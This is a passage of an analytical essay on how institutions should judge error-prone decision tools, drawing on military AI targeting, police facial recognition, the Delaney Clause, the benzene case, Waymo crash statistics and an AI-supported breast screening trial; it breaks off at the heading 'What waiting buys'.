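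Whether Maven was involved matters less than how easy the building was to check. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target, so a low rate of wrong targets across the campaign would not be a defence. If the reports are right, the strike is much more like the case of the hospital's unread fault message than that of the woman whose medicine hid her sepsis.

Speed may have been part of the problem. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Staff would have prepared many of those targets in advance and worked in parallel, so they may still have had time to check them. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues convincingly that a military which shortens the time for verification can't use lack of time as an excuse.

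The families have almost no chance of winning in court, as an earlier case shows. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy found that the ship's Aegis combat system had displayed correct data, including that the aircraft was climbing, and that the crew had misread it under stress. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, but in *Koohi v United States* (1992) an appeals court dismissed all the claims because American law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

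In June senators sought to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon submitted its investigation of Minab (Newsday, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded that it release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

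Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to be the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives with no power to make law, asked whether existing law can deal with AI tools that recommend targets. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could examine the general danger but not establish what happened in Minab.

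Just Security, a journal on law and national security, describes the general danger much as Green does. If operators lose the skill and confidence to question an AI's recommendations, their oversight may become "a procedural formality". An inquiry could check whether this happened in Minab from the date of the target file, what Maven displayed, who reviewed it and for how long. The Pentagon presumably has most of these records and could publish a summary without revealing how it finds targets.

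### Shaun Thompson and his brother

Shaun Thompson volunteers with a group that supports young people in parts of London affected by youth violence. On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched him to a watchlist picture of his brother. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. *Facial recognition fight*, by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported his case, adds that the stop lasted over 20 minutes, although he showed several identity documents.

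Any face-matching system will sometimes confuse brothers, so the Met accepted false alerts like this one when it began using the cameras. The officers had good reason to speak to the man, but their treatment of him after he produced his documents is much harder to defend.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the policy set clear enough limits on both and required senior approval and a proportionality assessment for each deployment.

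The ruling covered only the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty, so the court didn't decide those points. Page (2026) says in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* notes that the court examined the general policy, not the facts of Thompson's stop.

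The Met paid Thompson a settlement over those facts, but Big Brother Watch doesn't give the amount. He got no public ruling on whether the officers had treated him properly, and other forces got no guidance from his case. Before it reached court, the claim led the Met to review its policy and stop putting people on watchlists merely for being victims or associates of someone else on the list. Thompson is seeking to appeal.

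### What people are owed

If an institution knowingly uses a tool that will harm some people by mistake, it owes those people more than a low error rate. The institution and the public benefit from the tool, while someone like Thompson suffers the harm without having agreed to it.

An institution that uses such a tool has to keep records, because nobody can investigate an error without them. For each alarm, the records should include the input data, the software version, the threshold, the output, and who acted on it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a criminal case, and a subpostmaster prosecuted in the UK's Horizon scandal could easily have needed records from years earlier.

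People also need to know when a tool played a part in what happened to them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state sent many of the notices to online accounts that people no longer checked, and some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. A later review of 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made on its own showed that 93% were wrong. Police can't tell a suspect about a search while they are still investigating, but they could do so after ruling that person out.

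An objection is useful only if it reaches someone who can consider new evidence and reverse the decision. Thompson was carrying good evidence of his identity, but officers kept asking for his fingerprints. A police force could instruct officers to end a stop once the person produces reliable identification in another name, unless they have a separate reason to continue.

Institutions should also correct errors that affected people who didn't complain. Thompson told the court that he feared another false match, and he has reason to, because he still looks like his brother. The Met could prevent another one by storing a template of his face to rule him out, though he might not want the police to keep one. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000, agreed not to arrest people on such matches alone,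 and promised to review its cases back to 2017. That review could help people who never knew why the police suspected them.

Compensation shouldn't always depend on proving fault, because some harmful errors are nobody's fault. Vaccines, for example, seriously injure a very small number of people even when everyone does their job. Since 1988 the United States has used a tax on vaccines to compensate these people, who don't have to show that the maker was careless. Police could likewise compensate people for wrongful stops without requiring proof of fault. Metropolitan Police officers spoke to six people after false alerts in the year to September 2025, so paying each of them £500 would have cost £3,000. Payments that small wouldn't deter carelessness, so anyone officers treated badly should keep the right to sue for more.

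### Britain's planned watchdog

The British government announced its plan for a facial recognition law on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will be able to use the technology only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. All such tools will need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog will advise on standards and help the government write a binding code of practice. In extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

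The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will also apply to other public bodies and the new watchdog will take over the work of existing ones. This should make it clearer who is responsible for oversight. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has observed police forces using live cameras in different ways, and asks whether the new body will have enough money and expertise to inspect them. The details will come in a Police Reform Bill.

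The plan deals mostly with whether a force should use a tool, and much less with what happens to someone the tool misidentifies. The announcement includes no duty to notify people after a false match, no procedure for challenging one, and no compensation. An injunction against a whole force would be far too drastic a response to a stop like Thompson's. The code of practice could cover such cases by requiring forces to record every false match, tell the person in writing, and say where to complain.

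## When a demand for zero error amounts to a ban

After a wrongful stop or a missed case of sepsis, people often demand that the tool never make the same mistake again. Taken literally, that demand leads to a ban:

1. Every usable tool makes some errors.
2. A rule that permits no errors therefore permits no use of any such tool.
3. Whoever makes the rule has therefore banned the tool, whether or not they meant to.

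A demand for zero error may not end a tool's use immediately. The Metropolitan Police's cameras produced ten false alerts in 203 deployments. If the force had to withdraw them after the first false alert, it could expect to use them about 20 times and make just under 100 arrests first.

### What a stricter limit costs

Suppose a detector gives every case a score. The scores of real cases and non-cases each follow a normal curve, and their averages are two standard deviations apart. This is a fairly good detector, since a randomly chosen real case outscores a randomly chosen non-case 92% of the time.

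If the institution permits a false positive rate of 1%, it has to put the alarm threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average non-case, because 1% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. The average real case is only 2 standard deviations above the average non-case, so it falls short of the threshold, and only 37% of real cases raise an alarm. In general,

sensitivity = Φ(d − z)

where d is the distance between the two averages, z is how far above the average non-case the threshold has to be, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x.

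| Permitted false positive rate | Sensitivity if the averages are 2 standard deviations apart | Sensitivity if they are 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 61% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 23% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% |

If the scores of non-cases follow a normal curve, which has no upper limit, some will exceed any threshold, so the only way to rule out false alarms is never to raise an alarm. A much better detector can meet a strict limit on false alarms and still catch many cases, but a limit of zero prevents it from raising any alarms. A rule against any misses forces the detector to flag every patient, so a nurse can't use the alerts to tell which patients need attention.

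Tools sometimes get through a test without an error, as the Home Office's new face-matching software did. But, as the rule of three shows, a test without errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. A good tool can meet a standard as high as no errors in 3,000 trials, but nobody could show that it will never make an error.

### The nirvana approach

The economist Harold Demsetz described the reasoning behind such demands in a 1969 essay, *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint*. He complained that economists treated policy as a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", and called this the nirvana approach. He argued that the real choice is between arrangements that could exist. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets spend too little on research. Demsetz replied that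 this didn't show that a real government would do better.

The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes three fallacies that Demsetz named in the nirvana approach, and a hospital could commit all of them when judging a sepsis alert. It commits "the grass is always greener" fallacy if it rejects an alert that misses one case in ten without checking how many cases its nurses miss. It commits "the fallacy of the free lunch" if it tells the maker to halve the misses and expects no extra false alarms. It commits the "people could be different" fallacy if its plan depends on tired staff watching every patient closely at four in the morning.

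People who favour a tool can make the same mistake. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, complains that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach. A software company makes a similar mistake when it compares its tool's advertised accuracy with nurses' actual record. Advertised figures can be too favourable, and the hospital in Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model performed worse than Epic's published figures.

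Under Demsetz's approach, an institution compares real arrangements with each other. A ban is one of those arrangements, and sometimes it is the better one.

### The Delaney Clause

The best-documented attempt to legally require zero risk concerns chemicals in food. In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). In 1958 Congress adopted his clause, under which no food additive can count as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960.

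A ban like this covers more substances as science improves, even if its wording stays the same. Industry lawyers counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. By the 1990s, chemists could detect some pesticides at a few parts per trillion. Congress had made an exception for drugs given to farm animals if approved tests found no residue in the meat. When regulators asked whether a residue too small to matter could count as no residue, the Justice Department (1995) said it could not once a test had detected it.

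In 1986 the FDA tried to avoid applying the clause to two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. It approved both, although they had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used the orange dye throughout their lives, the chance of one extra cancer among them would have been at most about 1 in 80. The same use of the red dye would have caused at most 27 extra cancers, or about one every three years.

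The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould poison every 250 days carried nine times the risk of the red dye. It also recognized that the clause could make people less safe, because a manufacturer that can't use a cancer-causing dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million may switch to one that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million.

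The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". The law required the agency to weigh factors such as how much of a dye people would consume, except when the danger was cancer, in which case the agency had to refuse approval. Scientists had also asked Congress in 1960 to let the agency permit minute amounts, but a House committee rejected the request because it would weaken the clause.

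The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the same thing with four pesticides, and the Ninth Circuit stopped it in 1992. The EPA could allow a cancer-causing pesticide on raw crops if the benefits outweighed the risks, but the Delaney Clause applied if processing raised the concentration above the limit for the raw crop. Drying four kilograms of grapes into one kilogram of raisins can quadruple the concentration without adding any pesticide, so the same residue could be legal in the grapes and illegal in the raisins. The EPA pointed out that the clause could bar some pesticides while riskier ones stayed on the market. The court replied that only Congress could change the law.

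In 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. Growers, chemical suppliers and environmental groups all supported the change. For cancer, the EPA takes the new standard to mean a lifetime risk of no more than about 1 in a million. That is still very strict. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in a million risk of death *per year* as broadly acceptable, which adds up to about 75 in a million over a lifetime.

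The clause still applies to dyes and other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow, because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The FDA (2025) said that the way the dye causes cancer in these rats "does not occur in humans". The clause required the ban even though the agency concluded, in its formal order in the Federal Register (2025), that the dye met the ordinary safety standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. The ban takes effect for food in January 2027 and for medicines a year later.

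### "Safe" and "risk-free"

Benzene, a chemical found in petrol, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The law required OSHA to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffered material harm to their health. OSHA reasoned that because nobody had shown any dose of a carcinogen to be safe, it should set the limit as low as industry could manage without ruin. This standard is stricter than Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable".

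The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The five disagreed on the reasons, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion. He argued that "safe" "is not the equivalent of 'risk-free'", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. He reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk, so OSHA first had to show that 10 parts per million probably did.

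Stevens gave two examples to show when a risk is "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could err on the side of caution where reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

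He also relied on the law's history. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick objected that officials might read it as requiring them to "ban all occupations in which there remains some risk of injury", and Congress changed the wording. Chief Justice Warren Burger made the same point in a separate opinion, calling perfect safety "a chimera".

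Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought Stevens had invented the significant-risk test. OSHA had heard 95 witnesses and found that benzene was dangerous above 1 part per million, but nobody could yet say how dangerous. Marshall argued that requiring a number would either leave workers exposed to the risk until one was available or force the agency to mislead the public with an estimate based on overly speculative assumptions.

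An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, but OSHA rejected his estimate. It implies a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one that might well be significant. It also implies recurring costs of about $100 million for each life saved, based on $34 million a year and excluding more than $450 million in startup costs. The witness counted only cancers, so the real benefit may have been larger. OSHA needed to make this kind of argument, but its policy on carcinogens didn't require it to.

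Still, OSHA hadn't demanded zero. Its limit left benzene legal and in wide use, and the word "feasible" already barred it from shutting down whole industries. The remark about chimeras was aimed at a more extreme rule than the one before the court. Marshall's dissent shows that the argument against perfection applies to regulators' evidence as well as to products. A court that let an agency act only on exact proof of the danger would in effect ban regulation. The plurality didn't require such proof, and in 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a risk estimate that made the rule much easier to defend, though this came nine years after the first attempt.

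### When the argument fails

Defenders of a tool often accuse its critics of demanding perfection when the critics have asked only for a high standard. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is extremely strict, but it does not ban airliners, because manufacturers can design aircraft to meet it. If a limit rules out one tool but not others, that tool may be too inaccurate for the job, as the polygraph was for finding spies.

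A high standard can still amount to a ban if nobody can prove that a tool meets it. No developer could collect enough pictures to earn Levy and Perl's certificate for an automatic emergency brake, even if the brake never failed. Whoever sets a standard therefore has to say what evidence would show that a tool meets it, and check that somebody could collect it.

Careless drafting can also turn a high standard into an impossible one. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". No large collection of hospital records is error-free or complete. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

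The argument is also much weaker if the tool can leave hard cases to a person. Suppose the detector whose averages are two standard deviations apart has two thresholds. It raises an alarm above the higher one, gives the all-clear below the lower one, and refers everything in between to a nurse. If the hospital allows it to flag 1% of healthy patients and clear 1% of ill patients, it will flag 37% of ill patients and refer 62% to the nurse. With a single threshold and the same limit on false alarms, it would miss 63% of ill patients.

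The nurse also has to examine 62% of the healthy patients, but the tool does more than a third of the work with very few mistakes. At a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each kind of error, this detector would refer about 96% of patients and hardly be worth having, while the better detector in the table would refer only 39%. At a limit of zero, both would refer everyone. Abstaining therefore makes strict limits practical, but not a limit of zero. The hospital also needs to limit referrals, because otherwise a maker could achieve a very low error rate with a tool that decides almost nothing.

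Some tools already abstain whenever they give no alert. When a face-matching camera fails to recognise a wanted man, the police are usually no worse off than if they had no camera. They can therefore set a very strict limit on false alarms and still benefit from the few people it finds. A sepsis alert's silence is more dangerous, because a nurse may take it as reassurance.

Telling legislators that their rule amounts to a ban is no objection if they wanted a ban. The House committee of 1960 knew that its clause would forbid tiny doses, and chose to forbid them. The argument works only against people who say they would accept the tool if it were good enough. A simple way to test this is to ask what error rate they would accept. People who name a figure want a high standard, while those who reject every figure may be comparing the tool with an ideal, or may want to forbid it for reasons unrelated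 to its error rate.

### Reasons for a deliberate ban

A ban does little harm if the thing it forbids has little value. Delaney said that colourings had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". The formula for when to act, p > H ÷ (H + B), supports the same conclusion, because the required probability rises towards certainty as the benefit B shrinks towards zero. A demand for near-perfect safety is reasonable for a lipstick dye, but much less reasonable for a sepsis alert that finds patients nurses miss.

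How much harm a ban does also depends on the substitutes. After the ruling on the four pesticides, a spokesman for the California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers could probably find other chemicals or methods, though they were nervous about what might be banned next. But when a rule is based only on the risk of the banned substance, no one can check whether the substitute is worse. Osteen makes this criticism of the Delaney Clause in *Pesticide Regulation Issues*, and this seems to be the clause's most serious fault.

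Bans are also simple to enforce. Anyone can check whether the police have parked a camera van in the high street. An auditor would have to review thousands of scans to check that the cameras make fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, and hire volunteers to measure misses. However, the history of the Delaney Clause shows that agencies can be slow to enforce even a simple rule. The FDA concluded in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats and stopped its use in cosmetics, but the dye remains legal in food until 2027. The agency banned it in food only after campaigners petitioned it. The EPA was slow too. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, by 1994 the EPA had proposed ending the approvals that the Ninth Circuit had ruled against, but it had not withdrawn the matching limits for raw crops, even though its own policy required it to.

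Distrust of risk estimates is a better reason. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress in 1960 that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. By 1986 scientists were offering estimates, but they had to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and one of the two assessments of the cosmetic dyes came from the industry's trade association. The FDA regarded any risk below 1 in a million as negligible. The panel's figure would have to be 19,000 times too low for the orange dye to exceed that level, which is hard to believe, but only nine times too low for the red dye. Estimates of a decision-support tool's error rate can be wrong by a factor approaching nine. Two tests of the cameras that Essex Police uses put the miss rate at 11% and 49%, a more than fourfold difference.

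A ban based on distrust of estimates should end when the estimates become trustworthy. Flemming promised to come back to Congress once scientists could set safe doses. Congress took 36 years to change how a similar, older clause applied to pesticides, and it has never changed the clause on colourings. A legislature that bans a tool because nobody can yet measure its errors should set a date for reviewing the ban and say what evidence would justify lifting it.

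Some bans apply regardless of a system's error rate. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile. A more accurate system would be no more acceptable, because it would still treat people as criminals for things they haven't done. The Act also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, whatever its error rate, except for listed purposes such as finding abducted children or suspects in serious crimes. Many opponents of autonomous weapons likewise hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

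Accuracy tests can't resolve objections like these, and people who hold them weaken their case by basing it on errors. Big Brother Watch can no longer say that most of the Met's alerts are wrong, but anyone who objects to the police scanning three million faces to make 962 arrests has as much reason to as before.

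## Is it enough to be better than present practice?

The usual alternative to demanding perfection is to use a tool once it does better than what it would replace. National Law Review's *How Perfect Will AI Need to Be?* (2021) states that "AI needs to be compared to the current system, not the ideal system." This standard leaves open how much better the tool has to be, and better than whom. The best evidence comes from driverless cars and breast screening.

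### Releasing cars that are 10% safer

The classic statement of this rule is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND Corporation study that modelled American road deaths under two kinds of policy. One lets the public buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other delays sales until they are 75% or 90% safer. The study's 500 scenarios differed in how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, and how much safer ordinary cars became. In the long term, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

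RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Automated cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Almost all the benefit of automated cars comes after they have become much safer and more widely used. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads. When automated cars are 10% safer than human drivers and cover 2% of the miles, they save 0.02 × 0.1 × 40,000, or 80 lives a year. When they are 90% safer and cover 60% of the miles, they save 21,600 a year. Introducing them early helps mainly by making that later stage arrive sooner.

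This reasoning would also justify allowing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, which most of its supporters would not want. Cars that were 10% more dangerous would kill an additional 80 people a year at first, but that harm would be small compared with the benefit of reaching the later stage even one year sooner. Anyone who would still refuse to allow them believes that a regulator owes something to the people on the road today, whatever the total number of deaths over fifty years.

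The model also assumes that cars improve largely because many of them are on the road. It leaves out hacking, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, and thought cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing automated vehicles, and said this had not influenced the study.

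The industry followed neither policy. No company sold driverless cars to the public in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and gradually expanded to other cities. Its cars became much safer than human drivers without mass sales, which weakens the case for selling cars that are only 10% safer.

### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. Waymo compares the crashes they had with the crashes average local drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

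| Crashes in which | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Anyone was hurt | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, but not for uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo calculates the human figures from police records for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The comparison depends heavily on location, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco taxis have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in that city, but only 66% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix.

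Waymo also adjusts its count of human drivers' injury crashes upward, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day or show how the cars perform in snow. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

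A company's figures about its own product need an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had.

Companies had been reporting incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage, so to make the comparison fair, the IIHS researchers kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies, including 64 in which a Waymo car was driving itself. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. If the researchers had wrongly discarded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's total would still be 36% lower than the human total.

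IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The evidence therefore supports only Waymo's cars in these cities.

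### A trial with 106,000 women

The evidence from breast screening is stronger because researchers could assign women to screening methods at random. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI sent most scans to only one.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that appeared between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

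| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Present practice was far from perfect, since about a quarter of the cancers in the second group appeared after a clear scan.

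Before seeing the results, the researchers decided that AI-supported screening would count as no worse than present practice if the 95% range for the change in cancers between screenings stayed below a 20% increase. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore narrowly met the test, though the trial doesn't rule out a small increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were less often large or invasive in the AI group.

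Across both kinds of cancer, doctors diagnosed 420 cases in the AI group and 355 in the other, although chance should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. A gap that large would arise by luck only about 2% of the time. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that ordinary screening would have found a round later. Others may be growths that would never have caused harm, in which case treating them did harm, and counting them makes the AI's sensitivity look better than it is. Finding fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round of screening would support the explanation that the AI found them earlier.

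*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's national programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans with AI, up from 7.0 without it, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Which driver?

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose drunk drivers cover 1% of miles and cause 30% of deaths. The other drivers then have a death rate per mile about 29% below the average. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver would be about 27% more dangerous than the average sober driver.

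Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi, full of safety features, with a population of cars, some of which are more than 20 years old.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads will be safer than they would be without these vehicles. Courts use almost the same phrase to decide whether someone is guilty of careless driving. But nobody records careful drivers' miles separately, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo gives this reason for using the average driver as its benchmark.

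The two standards are useful for different purposes. To predict whether fewer people will be hurt, a regulator should compare the tool with whatever it will replace. A taxi may replace a drunk man driving home, or it may replace a bus, which is much safer than a car. To judge whether the car behaved acceptably in a particular crash, the careful driver is the better standard, because a good average safety record doesn't excuse driving through a red light.

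The choice of standard matters much less when the tool is far better than average. On the assumption about drunk drivers above, an 82% reduction compared with all drivers would still be a reduction of about 75% compared with sober ones. Limiting the comparison to newer cars also makes little difference. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

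### Different victims

A tool can reduce total harm and still hurt people who would otherwise have been safe. Suppose automated cars cut deaths in a city from 100 to 80 a year, with 30 fewer passengers killed and 10 more pedestrians. The French railway rule GAMAB, which is based only on overall safety, would allow this. The pedestrians could fairly object to bearing a risk when only the passengers benefit from the ride.

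Waymo's figures don't show such a shift. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

Requiring that no one be worse off would rule out nearly every safety measure. Between 1990 and 2008, American airbags killed about 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children, while saving many thousands. Regulators kept airbags but allowed manufacturers to reduce their force, and later required designs that were safer for children and small adults. An institution can similarly keep a decision-support tool if it publishes results for each group and treats worse results for any group as a fault to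 correct, even when the average is good.

### One fault in every copy

Two doctors seldom make the same mistake at the same time, but every copy of a program can. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of developing a bad habit that harms 10 patients, which would harm an average of 100 patients a year in total. A shared tool with a 0.5% chance per year of a fault that harms 10 patients in every hospital would harm an average of 50. The tool would halve the average harm, but in one year out of 200 it would harm 10,000 patients at once.

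Waymo has had shared faults, though with much milder consequences. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases, some after an earlier attempted fix. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road in many parts of the city while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do, a disruption that crash rates don't measure.

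The reply is that a fault shared by a whole fleet can also be fixed across the whole fleet. Once Waymo corrects its software, every car gets the correction, whereas new human drivers repeat the mistakes of the previous year's. This is a good reply if the company finds the fault early and the correction works. It doesn't help if the first sign of trouble is a disaster, and it doesn't cover a deliberate attack on the whole fleet, which has no real equivalent among human drivers. Staged releases, and keeping a different tool or trained staff in reserve, reduce the danger of everything failing at once, which a better average error rate can't do.

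### When nobody has measured present practice

A comparison between a tool and human practice is only as reliable as the less certain of its two figures, which is often the human one. About half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of injury crashes, go unreported, according to IIHS. No one has measured how often police officers without cameras stop the wrong person.

People easily exaggerate how much better a tool is than present practice. The same National Law Review article that asks for fair comparisons says that AI is "1000 times better" than trained specialists at spotting lung cancer on X-rays. If specialists find at least half of the cancers, a tool can find at most twice as many.

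An institution with poor records need not reject a tool for good, because it can measure its present practice before changing anything, or run the tool alongside that practice, as in Sweden. In the meantime, it can work out how wrong the human figure would have to be to reverse the result. If a tool seems 10% better, an error of a little over 10% in the baseline would reverse it. Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would disappear only if the true human rate were less than a fifth of the estimate. An institution should therefore demand a larger advantage when it knows less about its own errors.

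### What waiting buys

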